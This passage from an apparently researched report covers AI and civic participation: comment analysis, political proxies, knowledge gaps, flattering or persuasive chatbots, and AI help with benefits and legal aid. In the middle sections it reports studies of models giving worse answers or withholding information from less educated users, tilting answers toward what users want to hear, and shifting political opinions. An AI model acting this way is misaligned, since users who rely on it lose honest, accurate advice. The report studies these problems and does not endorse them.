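
Officials can also use AI to cope with the extra comments. At least seven US federal agencies report using it to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. This could help people who write without AI, because staff faced with 50,000 letters may read only a few, while software can search them all and find the one that mentions a blocked drain.

Spangher and colleagues built a system for their research that does a similar job, so its error rates give some idea of what to expect. It extracts the points in each comment and finds the agency's response to them. In the 2017 internet case, where the agency had cited particular comments by number, the system found 88% of about 1,200 known matches between comments and responses. People who checked samples of its work agreed with 95% of its labels.

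However, one of the system's models performed unevenly. On a scale where 1 means no missed or false matches, it scored 0.73 or more for four agencies and less than 0.1 for six others, which had very few examples to test it on. A second model checked the suggested matches but couldn't recover any that the first had missed. About 29% of comments had already dropped out because records were unavailable or the software couldn't read the files. Scanned handwritten letters are especially likely to cause such problems, and people who don't use computers are more likely to send them.

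A good overall accuracy score can hide this kind of loss. Suppose a council receives 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them handwritten letters, and its software misses 12% of the total. If the errors are evenly spread, it misses 120 handwritten letters. But it could also miss 500 handwritten letters and 700 other comments. The software would be 88% accurate in both cases, but in the second it would miss half the handwritten letters. To detect this, an agency would need to measure accuracy separately for handwritten and plainly worded letters.

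*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* (2025) tested how well 18 AI models summarized 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten subjects, such as technology and public policy. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views, and they were also affected by the order in which the models received the opinions. The study didn't test whether the models represent plainly written opinions less well than polished ones.

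Officials cannot rely on a second AI model to check whether a summary is fair. In one study, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it. Ordinary AI models rated the same summaries, but the correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. A model trained specifically for the task reached about 0.48. Officials who want to know whether a summary is fair should therefore show it to some of the people whose letters it covers.

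SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former US officials warn courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI's help. US agencies must respond to significant comments, so if software misses one, the person who wrote it may have grounds to sue. But suing takes money, and a company is more likely to have it than a pensioner whose handwritten letter was overlooked.

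### AI political proxies

If AI can both write and read comments, people might not need to take part themselves. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about technology and democracy, have explored the idea of an AI political proxy, which would learn a person's views and take part in policy debates on their behalf.

The case for AI proxies is that nobody has time to follow every decision that affects them. A working parent might care about bus timetables, school meals and air pollution, but will probably miss all three consultations. Companies pay lobbyists to follow such consultations. Proxies could give everyone a cheap lobbyist, and officials would hear from people who now stay silent. Schneier and Sanders also warned in 2023 that AI could automate lobbying for those who already have influence.

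One objection is that AI proxies may not represent people accurately. Spangher and colleagues compared the points people made about proposed rules with those generated by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Share of points that | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for changes to the proposal | 44% | 86% |
| Oppose it | 30% | 5% |
| Are about procedure | 16% | 60% |
| Appeal to values | 27% | 5% |
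| Draw on personal experience | 6% | 1% |

An AI proxy for someone who wanted a rule scrapped might therefore politely suggest amendments instead. Most of the models tested agreed most often with comments from government bodies and least often with those from labor unions. GPT-5 agreed with industry on 68% of the points where the two could be compared, and with unions on 61%. Llama 3.3, an older model, agreed with unions on only 26%. Other human commenters also disagreed with unions relatively often, but less often than the models did.

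Telling a model to write as a union or an environmental group didn't solve this. The models reproduced more of the points that people had made, but mainly because they wrote several times as much. This isn't a complete test of a proxy, because the models were told only what kind of group to speak for, while a real proxy might have years of someone's messages and could ask them questions. Newer models may also do better.

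Another objection is that people who never read what their proxy sends can't correct it, or learn from the debate and change their minds. A proxy that needed approval for each comment would avoid this, but giving approval would take up some of the time the proxy was supposed to save. California's SB 1159 may rule out a fully automatic proxy, because someone who comments on every decision by every agency is not participating at an ordinary rate.

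Proxies could also leave non-users further behind. If 60% of residents have a proxy that comments on every decision, and 1% of the others write in, non-users send fewer than 1% of the comments, and their representation ratio is below 0.02. The numbers would be fair only if everyone had a proxy, including people who have decided not to use AI.

### Does discounting protect non-users?

If officials respond to the flood of letters by giving each one less weight, non-users don't get a fairer share of the influence that letters still have. In the library example, non-users are half the town but send 39 of the 279 letters, or 14%, so their representation ratio is 0.28. Counting each letter for half as much leaves the ratio at 0.28.

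Non-users do benefit if officials turn to a source that represents them better. In the earlier example of an unpopular proposal, 70% of AI users and 20% of non-users were in favour, or 45% of everyone. In a town like this one, 63% of the letters would support the proposal. An official who gave equal weight to the letters and an accurate survey would estimate support at 54%, while one who used only the survey would arrive at the correct figure of 45%.

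Surveys can't fully replace letters, because they measure only what somebody thought to ask about. If one street's drains flood whenever it rains, a letter may be the only way the council will find out. An official who stops reading letters because AI has made them easy to write loses that information. Someone who wrote without AI is hurt as much as anyone, and can't as easily write another letter. Officials can instead read letters for facts and arguments without treating the number of letters as a measure of public opinion. US law already allows federal agencies to do this, but it is harder for elected officials, who may need the letter writers' votes.

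Discounting messages also harms people less if they have other ways to reach officials. If the South Coast board had ignored every email, it would still have heard from the gas company, the local governments and the business groups that opposed the rules. A resident with asthma who couldn't attend the meeting and belonged to no group might have had no way to reach the board except in writing.

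## Access to political and practical information

That resident could write to the board only after learning that it was about to vote. To influence a public decision or benefit from one, people need to know that it is coming, who makes it, what they are entitled to and what others in their position have obtained. An AI advisor can help them find out all four. Whether its users end up better informed than non-users depends on what they ask, how good the answers are and where non-users get their information.

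### How information becomes bargaining power

In the bargaining formula, learning about the rent tribunal improves a tenant's disagreement point, and knowing what her neighbours pay raises her bargaining weight. People need to know even earlier who will make a decision and when, because an objection that arrives the day after a vote is too late to affect it.

Small differences add up when people need several pieces of information at once. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another know each of the four things, and that knowing one doesn't make people more likely to know the others. Then 41% of the first group know all four, compared with 13% of the second. If AI raised the second group's figure to 95% for just one of the four, the share of that group who know all four would rise to only 21%. In reality, people who know one of these things are more likely to know the rest, so the gap between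 the groups would be smaller.

### The knowledge gap

*Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) proposed the *knowledge-gap hypothesis*, which says that when a subject gets more media coverage, people of higher social status learn about it faster than people of lower status. Both groups learn, but the gap between them tends to grow.

Tichenor and his co-authors measured status by education and gave five reasons for the gap. Educated people tend to read more easily, already know more about the subject, talk to more people who discuss it, and choose to follow more news. The fifth reason was that most public affairs news appeared in print and catered to better-off readers.

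Opinion polls on space travel fit the hypothesis. Among college-educated Americans, the share who believed that people would reach the moon rose from under 20% in 1949 to over 80% in 1965. Among those who had only been to grade school, it rose to just 38%.

A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of whether the knowledge gap between education groups narrows when people lose a source of news. After a week without local papers, college-educated residents of one community answered an average of 0.44 more questions correctly on an 11-question news quiz than residents with a high school education. In a nearby community that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08. But nobody had tested either community before the strike, and the one with a paper was smaller and better off, so the two communities' gaps may already have differed.

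The moon polls also stop before the belief had finished spreading, and at that stage, as with the adoption curve, a group that is merely late can look permanently behind. By the end of July 1969, presumably almost everyone knew that people could reach the moon. Tichenor and colleagues thought whether a gap closes may depend on whether the publicity continues. The medium also matters. Radio, for example, had already brought political news to rural Americans who had no daily newspaper.

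Chatbots could weaken some of the five causes. They can explain a planning notice in simple words, fill in the background and repeat an explanation as often as someone likes. They do much less to change what interests people, because most people ask only about things they already care about.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) reports a trial of a chatbot version of a *voting advice application*, a tool that helps people compare their views with those of political parties. People who used chatbots every day had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in political knowledge, compared with people who rarely or never used them. That would widen a gap between users and non-users. But people with moderately low confidence in their political abilities had 2.5 times the odds of the most confident, which would narrow a gap between less and more confident people. Both results rely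 on people's own impressions of what they learned, which may be wrong.

### Who asks AI for information

Most people who use chatbots for political matters want practical help. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Political content included anything to do with government, such as questions about how a benefit works. People asked for information, drafted text and worked through documents far more often than they gave opinions. The conversations came from people who had agreed to share them, so the 3.9% may not hold for everyone.

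Few people rely on chatbots for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the share of people worldwide who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% call them their main source. Among people who follow the news most intensively, 18% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. The knowledge-gap hypothesis would predict this difference. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* notes that chatbot use for news has not risen in Britain or the United States.

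There are similar differences in who expects to use AI for election information. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a poll of 1,892 registered US voters, 15% said in May that they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates. The figure was 21% for voters of colour and 12% for white voters. Among people who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress, it was 9%. For comparison, 4% of American voters looked for political information online in 1996, and 29% did in 2004.

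Estimates of how many British voters get political information from chatbots depend on how the question is asked. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used one to look into politics or current affairs. When the same survey asked where people had got political information in the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots.

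People with legal problems use AI about as much as American voters expect to. The law reform charity JUSTICE surveyed 3,287 people in the winter of 2025–26. Its report *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* found that 16.3% of the 1,428 respondents who had a legal dispute in the past two years had asked a chatbot for help.

| Use of chatbots | Everyone | Youngest group | Oldest group |
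|---|---|---|---|
| For news each week, worldwide (Reuters Institute) | 10% | 17% | 5% |
| Likely to ask about candidates, US voters (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*) | 15% | 21% (under 35) | 8% (over 65) |
| For a recent legal dispute, UK (JUSTICE) | 16% | 26% (18–24) | 10% (55–64) |

The chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey were more likely than others to be male and in work. They consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% relied on AI alone. They would probably have been better informed than non-users even without AI.

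AI use is spread more evenly when people want health information. In a May 2026 survey by KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, 29% of adults used AI for this purpose at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Use was around three in ten across income and education groups, though somewhat more common near the top. People with poor access to doctors also have more reason to ask AI. Texas 2036, a policy group, reports from an earlier KFF poll that 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for health information in the past year, compared with 31% of insured adults. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of low-income users gave the cost of care as a major reason for using it.

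The British government has a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, for questions about tax, benefits and visas. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The chatbot is now part of the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users at the time, or less than 1% of the population.

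### AI compared with a search engine

The best evidence on whether AI leaves people better informed comes from a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Luettgau et al.). Besides the voter survey, the study included randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each then researched two of the four subjects with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated the statements again.

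Researching a subject with either AI or search helped people tell true statements from false ones. The gap between their ratings of true and false statements grew by 0.26 points more on subjects they had researched than on those they hadn't. The estimated advantage of AI over search was 0.02 points. People using chatbots finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for those using search.

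Luettgau and colleagues' data don't quite establish their conclusion that AI and search work equally well. They had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 points as negligible, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so AI could be noticeably better or worse than search. At the top of that range, AI's advantage would be half the whole effect of doing research.

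American experiments support the same conclusion. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to get help from ChatGPT, Google or neither with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but did about as well as Google users on most measures.

*The News with ChatGPT*, a third and less reassuring study, assigned 921 people in the United States and India to different ways of finding news. Those who used GPT-4o felt they had learned more but were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when they had used it as a chatbot. People who overestimate what they have learned may stop looking for information too early.

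All of these participants had an assigned subject to research. Outside an experiment, a tenant may not realise there is anything to look up, and she won't find out from a chatbot that only responds to questions.

### Do all users get equally good answers?

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2024) found that early language models were less accurate for users with less education or weaker English, with the largest drop for users with both. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The models tested are now obsolete, and newer ones may not share the problem.

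*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) examines how models including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5 adjust their answers on subjects such as welfare based on users' stated identities and opinions. Two people asking about the same benefit cut could therefore get different accounts of it.

Voters on one side may also get worse advice because AI systems can read some sources but not others. Before Japan's general election in February 2026, researchers described voters with various opinions to five models from three companies and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, according to Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia. One of the researchers explains in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that news organisations increasingly block the software that collects text for AI,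 while some campaign websites remain open to it. All five models had this problem, so switching to a better one might not have helped.

Chatbots also make simpler mistakes. Just before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

Questions about public services have clearer answers, which makes errors easier to measure. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, tested leading models on *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a set of 22,066 questions and answers based on the British government's website. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models could not be relied on for questions about health, taxes and benefits. GOV.UK Chat, which draws its answers from official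 pages, was 90% accurate in the government's own tests, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

An AI advisor's errors add up when a task depends on several answers. Someone claiming a benefit might need to know whether they qualify, what counts as income, which form to use, what evidence to send and when the deadline is. Even if each answer has a 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

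People also get different information from the same model because they ask different questions. A tenant who asks how to budget for a rent increase may get good budgeting advice without learning that they may be able to challenge the increase at a tribunal. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people tend to phrase searches on both Google and ChatGPT in ways that reinforce what they already believe. Changing the search tool to give broader answers helped more than trying to change people's habits.

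### Advice that people want to hear

An AI advisor might know the right answer and still give a more pleasant one. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than its user about something that affects the user, such as the results of a tax reform. The AI aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off, so it tilts its answers towards what the user would like to believe.

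A user could correct for the tilt if she knew about it and it were always the same size. If her advisor added £100 to every estimate of what a reform would bring her, she could subtract £100. In the model, though, the AI's answers also become less responsive to the facts, and no user can fully correct for that.

A simplified example shows why. A voter hopes that a reform will help her and thinks the chance is 50%. An honest advisor answers "yes" if it will help and "no" if it won't. A pleasing advisor answers "yes" whenever the reform will help, and also half the time when it won't. If the voter knows this and hears "yes", the probability that the reform will help her is

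0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 67%

With an honest advisor it would be 100%. Knowing about the flattery stops her from being overconfident, but she can't tell which "yes" answers are false. She is still better off than with no advice, because following the pleasing advisor leads her to the right conclusion 75% of the time instead of 50%. A voter who doesn't suspect flattery would be certain that the same "yes" is true.

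Users who underestimate the tilt can also end up further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a simple model of two people with opposite leanings who each get advice tilted their way. On average, the gap between their estimates changes by

weight they give the advice × (2 × unexpected tilt − original gap)

Suppose one person expects to gain £100 a year from a reform and the other expects to lose £100, a gap of £200. Each gives the AI's advice a weight of one half. If both expect the full tilt in its answers, the gap shrinks to £100. If neither expects any tilt, a tilt of £60 in each answer shrinks the gap only to £160, and a tilt of £150 widens it to £250.

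In Egorov and Sonin's model, people who are already better informed get more informative and less tilted advice, which would widen the knowledge gap among AI users. Being good at spotting the tilt helps a user interpret each answer but can make the answers less informative. The distortion matters most when people's hopes and beliefs differ, so someone who wants a reform to work but doubts that it will is at greater risk than someone who is already convinced.

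Real chatbots may not behave like this. When Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support whatever users already believed, it affected their beliefs no differently from the ordinary version. But that trial involved short sessions on public issues. Some of the people who shared their conversations with JUSTICE were frightened or wanted a chatbot to agree that they had a case, so flattery may be more tempting in those conversations.

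### When AI tries to persuade

An AI can also push people towards what someone else wants them to believe. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the largest study so far, which found that AI can change political opinions through conversation. The study included nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations. Experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland also measurably shifted voters' preferences, according to Newsweek's *Why Chatbots Could Influence the Next Election* (2025).

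The trials by Luettgau and colleagues again found a smaller effect. Telling GPT-4o to flatter or persuade people changed the effect of research on their beliefs by only 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12. The main measure was belief in specific factual statements, so it would miss a voter who came to like a candidate more without accepting anything false. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* warns that models are getting more persuasive.

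Non-users are still affected by other people's political conversations with chatbots, because everyone lives under the same government. If a chatbot persuades enough users to elect a party that closes benefit offices, people who visit those offices in person will lose that service.

### When users know more than non-users

AI users have little advantage over people who search the web and read the results carefully. The difference may be even smaller because many non-users also read the AI summaries in search results. Users have a much larger advantage over people who look nothing up, perhaps because they find official documents hard to understand or need an answer late at night.

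Chatbots compare less favourably with a human adviser than with no adviser. Suppose 100 people qualify for a benefit and a chatbot correctly tells 90 of them so. If only 40 would otherwise have found out, 50 more people now know. But if a good benefits adviser would have told 95, relying on the chatbot leaves five fewer people informed. People who get a confident wrong answer may also be less likely to ask for help than people who know they don't have the answer. KFF found that 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health didn't follow up with a professional.

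AI users have no particular advantage when the information they need isn't public. A chatbot can find the average rent for an area, but not the rent a landlord agreed with another tenant in the building. A non-user who talks to that tenant may be better informed.

Using chatbots for news may eventually reduce the reporting available to everyone. Across 27 countries in the Reuters Institute survey, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and fewer than half of them (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. If news sites lose readers and income as a result, they may cut reporters, much as English local papers shrank when broadband spread. Even people who have never used a chatbot would then be less likely to read about a council vote before it happens.

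## Bringing AI help to people who do not use it

People who miss news of a council vote may still hear about it from a union representative or an advice worker, who can use AI on their behalf. Governments could also provide AI advisors or pay for private ones. Most of these ideas are new, but earlier trials examined the effects of helping people claim what they are owed, and which people that help fails to reach.

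### What help with applications achieved before AI

Many people who qualify for a benefit never claim it. *Take-up* is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit or service. In 2012, take-up of SNAP, the US programme once known as food stamps, was 83% overall but only 42% among older people.

*Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP but didn't receive it. A third of them got no letter. Another third got a letter saying they probably qualified and giving the state's phone number, and most also got a reminder postcard. The rest got almost the same mail, but with the number of a non-profit, Benefits Data Trust. Its staff filled in callers' applications over the phone, helped them gather documents and dealt with the state's follow-up questions.

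| | No letter | Letter only | Letter and help applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | – | 29% | 30% |
| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Cost per extra person enrolled | – | $20 | $60 |

The offer of help didn't persuade more people to call, but callers who got help were about twice as likely to enrol. The state rejected about 22% of applications in each of the three groups. Help therefore raised enrolment mainly by getting more callers to apply, without swamping the office with hopeless claims.

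A letter alone was the cheapest way to enrol each extra person. Adding help cost another $6 per person on the mailing list and enrolled seven more people in every hundred. That works out to about $86 per additional enrollee, much less than the $1,300 a year that new enrollees received on average.

But the neediest people were less likely to respond. SNAP pays more to poorer households, and the averages in the table imply that people who enrolled only because of the mailing got about $80 a month, compared with $146 for those who enrolled without it. The people the mailing enrolled were also healthier and more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The phone line could not help the 70% who never called, who were sicker than the callers and would probably have received higher benefits.

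In another trial, information without help had no measurable effect. J-PAL's *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* summarises this study, which Bettinger and colleagues published in 2012. The trial involved families with incomes under $45,000 at 156 H&R Block tax preparation offices. To get US government help with college costs, students had to complete a form with more than 100 questions.

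Some families got only a general brochure. Others got a personal estimate of the aid available and the prices of nearby colleges. A third group got this information and about eight minutes of help with the financial aid form. Software copied answers from the family's tax return, and a tax preparer asked the remaining questions. Among students who depended on their parents, help raised the share who submitted the form from 40% to 56%, and the share who enrolled in college from 34% to 42%. The programme cost $88 per participant, or about $1,100 for each additional student in this group who enrolled.

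Help made less difference to self-supporting adults who had never been to college. The share who submitted the form rose from 16% to 43%, but college enrolment rose only from 9.5% to 11%. Many presumably had jobs or children that a grant wouldn't make easier to manage. An AI trial that counts only completed forms could therefore make the help look much more useful than it is.

Information may have worked better for food benefits because many people hadn't known they qualified, and they then only had to make a phone call. For student aid, the obstacle was the long form, which people still had to fill out after learning the size of the grant.

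Sometimes an office can remove the obstacle itself. An AI advisor can't do much for an applicant who misses an interview because she is at work, but the office can let her start the interview at a time that suits her. Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023) tested this change with 65,000 SNAP applicants in Los Angeles and found that it raised approvals by six percentage points and doubled the number of early approvals.

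### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The staff at Benefits Data Trust knew one programme well, but many caseworkers at non-profits have to deal with a dozen or more. AI might help these caseworkers answer questions about the programmes they know less well, and their clients wouldn't need to use AI themselves.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Caseworkers without AI got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were correct.

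| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot made caseworkers more accurate on average, but its wrong suggestions made them much less accurate. On questions where the chatbot sometimes erred, caseworkers got 38% right on their own, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The results imply that a chatbot has to be right roughly four times in five to help with easy questions, but only about one time in five to help with the hardest. The four-in-five figure is very rough because only four of the questions in this comparison were easy.

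Trained caseworkers are supposed to catch the chatbot's mistakes before they reach a client, but in this trial their opinions of its accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also ignored a lot of good advice, and got only 65% of the hardest questions right even when the chatbot was always correct.

The gains might be smaller in real use. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so they would probably score above 49% in the office. The suggestions also appeared automatically, whereas a busy caseworker would have to decide to ask for them. The chatbot that inspired the study got 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions right but only 76% when it had to answer in its own words.

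Nava, the company that built that chatbot, also tried it in six Los Angeles organisations for 14 weeks. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. If a caseworker answers 40 hard questions a week and asks the chatbot about one, even a 27-point gain in accuracy on that question raises her overall accuracy by less than one point. Use fell over time, and was highest where managers kept encouraging it and staff had trained together. The evidence on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier was inconclusive.

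Nava has since moved on to AI delegates that fill in the applications. Nava says the software completes and submits the form while a caseworker supervises. According to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026), about a dozen staff at a children's agency in Riverside County were trying the tool, with support from a $1.5 million Google grant. Having software fill in the form is closer to what worked in the student aid trial, where software also copied over answers the family had already given.

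### Advice centres and legal aid

British advice charities have reported better results, though from less detailed studies. The government's page on *Caddy*, an AI tool for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, gives initial results from a randomised trial. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the tool's answers unchanged, and an answer took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check. Advisers with access were 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's problem. Six local offices were using the tool.

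According to Stanford Legal Design Lab, Citizens Advice requires that clients always speak to a human, that the AI tool use only approved sources, and that a supervisor review every answer. These rules protect clients who know nothing about AI and couldn't spot its errors. They also limit how far the service can grow, because twice as many questions take twice as much supervisor time.

Drafting letters is another common use. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots in which AI drafted over 500 letters setting out what advisers had told clients about their debts. More than 45% were ready to send, and another 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. This saves advisers time, though even a clear letter is only useful if the client acts on it.

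Legal aid offices have the most obvious use for extra capacity. In the United States, they turn away nearly half of the people who qualify, according to an estimate in Business Wire, which also reports a 2025 survey. In that survey, 74% of legal aid organisations already used AI, and 17% of respondents thought it could help them serve 50% more clients. If an office now serves 50 of every 100 people who qualify, a 50% increase would let it serve 75.

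That may be optimistic. Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* reports on an earlier month-long trial in which 91 legal aid workers got AI tools. Although 90% said they had become more productive, only a quarter called the increase medium or high. Texas Bar Practice's *Access to Justice* (2025) adds that lawyers who got extra training and support did noticeably better, so access alone is not enough even for lawyers.

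Building reliable tools for legal aid also takes longer than a good demonstration suggests. In 2026, five student teams at Stanford spent six months building tools with three legal aid organisations. Hagan and Al Haider (2026) report in *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* that none of the tools was ready for wide release. One tool interviewed disabled tenants and wrote letters to their landlords. In a long conversation, it could lose an early request, such as permission to keep an emotional support animal, and still produce a fluent, professional letter. A tenant who asked for one thing and got a letter about another might not notice until the landlord replied. The team fixed this by having the software store each important fact as the tenant mentioned it and write the letter from that record.

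Human advice is not especially expensive. A British government grant for early legal help supported about 110,000 clients in 18 months, according to Solicitor News' *Early legal support helped clients avoid court, interim review finds* (2026). Extending the grant for a year cost about £6.1 million, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Improving Outcomes Through Legal Support Grant Interim Report* (2026). If the extension reaches people at the same rate, it will cost roughly £80 per client. If AI let advisers help 50% more people for the same money, the cost would fall to about £55.

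Cheaper advice first helps people who are already seeking it. It does nothing for those who never seek it, and even free help sometimes reaches almost no one. Legal Futures' *Government early legal advice pilot “helped five people”* describes a British scheme that reached only five people. Benefits Data Trust could find likely claimants because Pennsylvania supplied a list of older people already receiving public health insurance. An advice centre without such a list mostly has to wait for people to come in.

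One advantage of libraries and unions is that people already visit or belong to them for other reasons. A librarian helping someone print a form could use AI to check it. A union representative could use it to prepare a member's grievance, or to notice that twenty members' payslips have the same wrong deduction. These uses are plausible, but most of the evidence so far comes from benefits caseworkers, advice charities and legal aid.

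### Government assistants, national models and vouchers

Governments can also offer AI help directly to the public. When researchers at Rutgers checked 56 US websites for SNAP benefits, only 11 had a chatbot. Four of those worked in Spanish, and one could check whether someone was likely to qualify. The language gap is among the easier ones to close. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes a test with people whose monthly payment hadn't arrived. One of them switched to Haitian Creole halfway through, and the chatbot continued in Creole. The test was small enough for staff to step in when someone needed more help.

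The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters to landlords and councils. The trial tests whether the chatbot reduces the number of people councils are legally required to help because of homelessness. A fall could mean that more people had kept their homes, but it could also mean that the chatbot had put some people off asking the council for help.

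A government assistant may be least useful when someone needs to challenge the government. GOV.UK Chat draws on official pages that describe the rules as departments understand them, but people who appeal often argue that a department has misunderstood the rules. The government would also pay for both the tool and any benefits it helped people win.

Pennsylvania had no such conflict of interest over SNAP. The federal government paid the benefits, while the state paid about $134 to process each application, so enrolling more people brought far more money into the state than it cost. That may be changing. Route Fifty reports that states will have to pay for a larger share of the programme if they make too many payment errors. An assistant that discourages doubtful claims could then save a state money, even though some of those claims would be valid. Governments could reduce this conflict by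 paying independent charities to run the assistants, as long as ministers can't easily cut a charity's funding for winning too many appeals.

A publicly funded national model would be more independent of AI companies, but somebody would still have to turn it into a tool that can read a tenancy agreement or submit a form. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) therefore proposes combining public access to computing power and independent models with common technical standards and rules that stop large platforms from shutting out competitors. The aim is for agents to serve their users instead of the platform they run on. These measures would mainly help charities and small companies build better tools, and non-users would benefit only if an intermediary used those tools for them.

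Vouchers for private AI subscriptions would be simpler to run, but much of the money would go to people who already use AI. About 41 of every 100 low-income Americans use chatbots. If half of those users and a tenth of the non-users claimed a voucher worth $240 a year, the government would spend about $6,200 per 100 people and gain six new users, at over $1,000 each. Existing users might get a better model, which Project Deal showed has some value. A voucher that people could also spend at an advice centre would do more for those who don't want a chatbot.

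### An agent with power of attorney

In *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Tiago Peixoto and Luke Jordan argue that people who can afford AI delegates will soon use them to deal with public services, whether or not governments approve. In Brazil, middle-class people already pay intermediaries (*despachantes*) to deal with the bureaucracy. Accountants in many places log in to government tax websites with their clients' passwords. If AI delegates have to operate in the same legal grey area, companies will charge more to cover the risk, and poorer people will go without.

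Their first proposal is an AI Opportunities Agency, which would look for ways to use AI agents to make public services easier to use and more equal. They see it as a counterpart to the government bodies that work on AI safety.

They also propose an Agent Power of Attorney. A person would choose an agent from an approved list and authorise it to sign digitally for particular services, such as renewing a driving licence or filing a tax return. The agent would have no other authority. Open banking already works similarly in many countries, where people can let approved companies manage their accounts.

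It is still unsettled whether an AI agent using a private website needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. In a US dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the court's early decisions point towards requiring both, according to Pattison and colleagues. A government that created an Agent Power of Attorney would settle the question for its own websites by giving its permission in advance.

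The government would pay approved companies a fixed fee for each application they completed successfully, and would offer its own public agent from the start. Peixoto and Jordan think that without one, private companies would capture the system. They point to Direct File, a free US government tax-filing service that began in 2024 after years of opposition from tax preparation firms. The government dropped it before the 2026 filing season, so a public option may not last even if it launches.

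A fixed fee would give companies a reason to raise their success rates, but also to avoid difficult cases. If the fee is £20, a company that spends £2 on a licence renewal and £60 on a disability claim will look for people with licences to renew. It would also earn nothing for correctly telling someone they don't qualify. Higher fees for harder claims and for people who had never claimed before would help, though officials would have to keep adjusting them.

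Peixoto and Jordan concede that the approved list could cause problems. If approval is slow, the list fills up with outdated agents and richer people buy better ones elsewhere. If approval is too easy, dishonest companies get the power to sign for people. The scheme is still a proposal, so nobody knows how serious either problem would be. A person who has never used a computer would also still need someone like the librarian or the advice worker to help them grant the power of attorney.

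The scheme is meant to bring in more applications. If it succeeded, those applications could add to the surges that Schmitz and colleagues documented, and lengthen queues unless the government hired more staff or simplified its decisions.

### Baseline agents and matched agents

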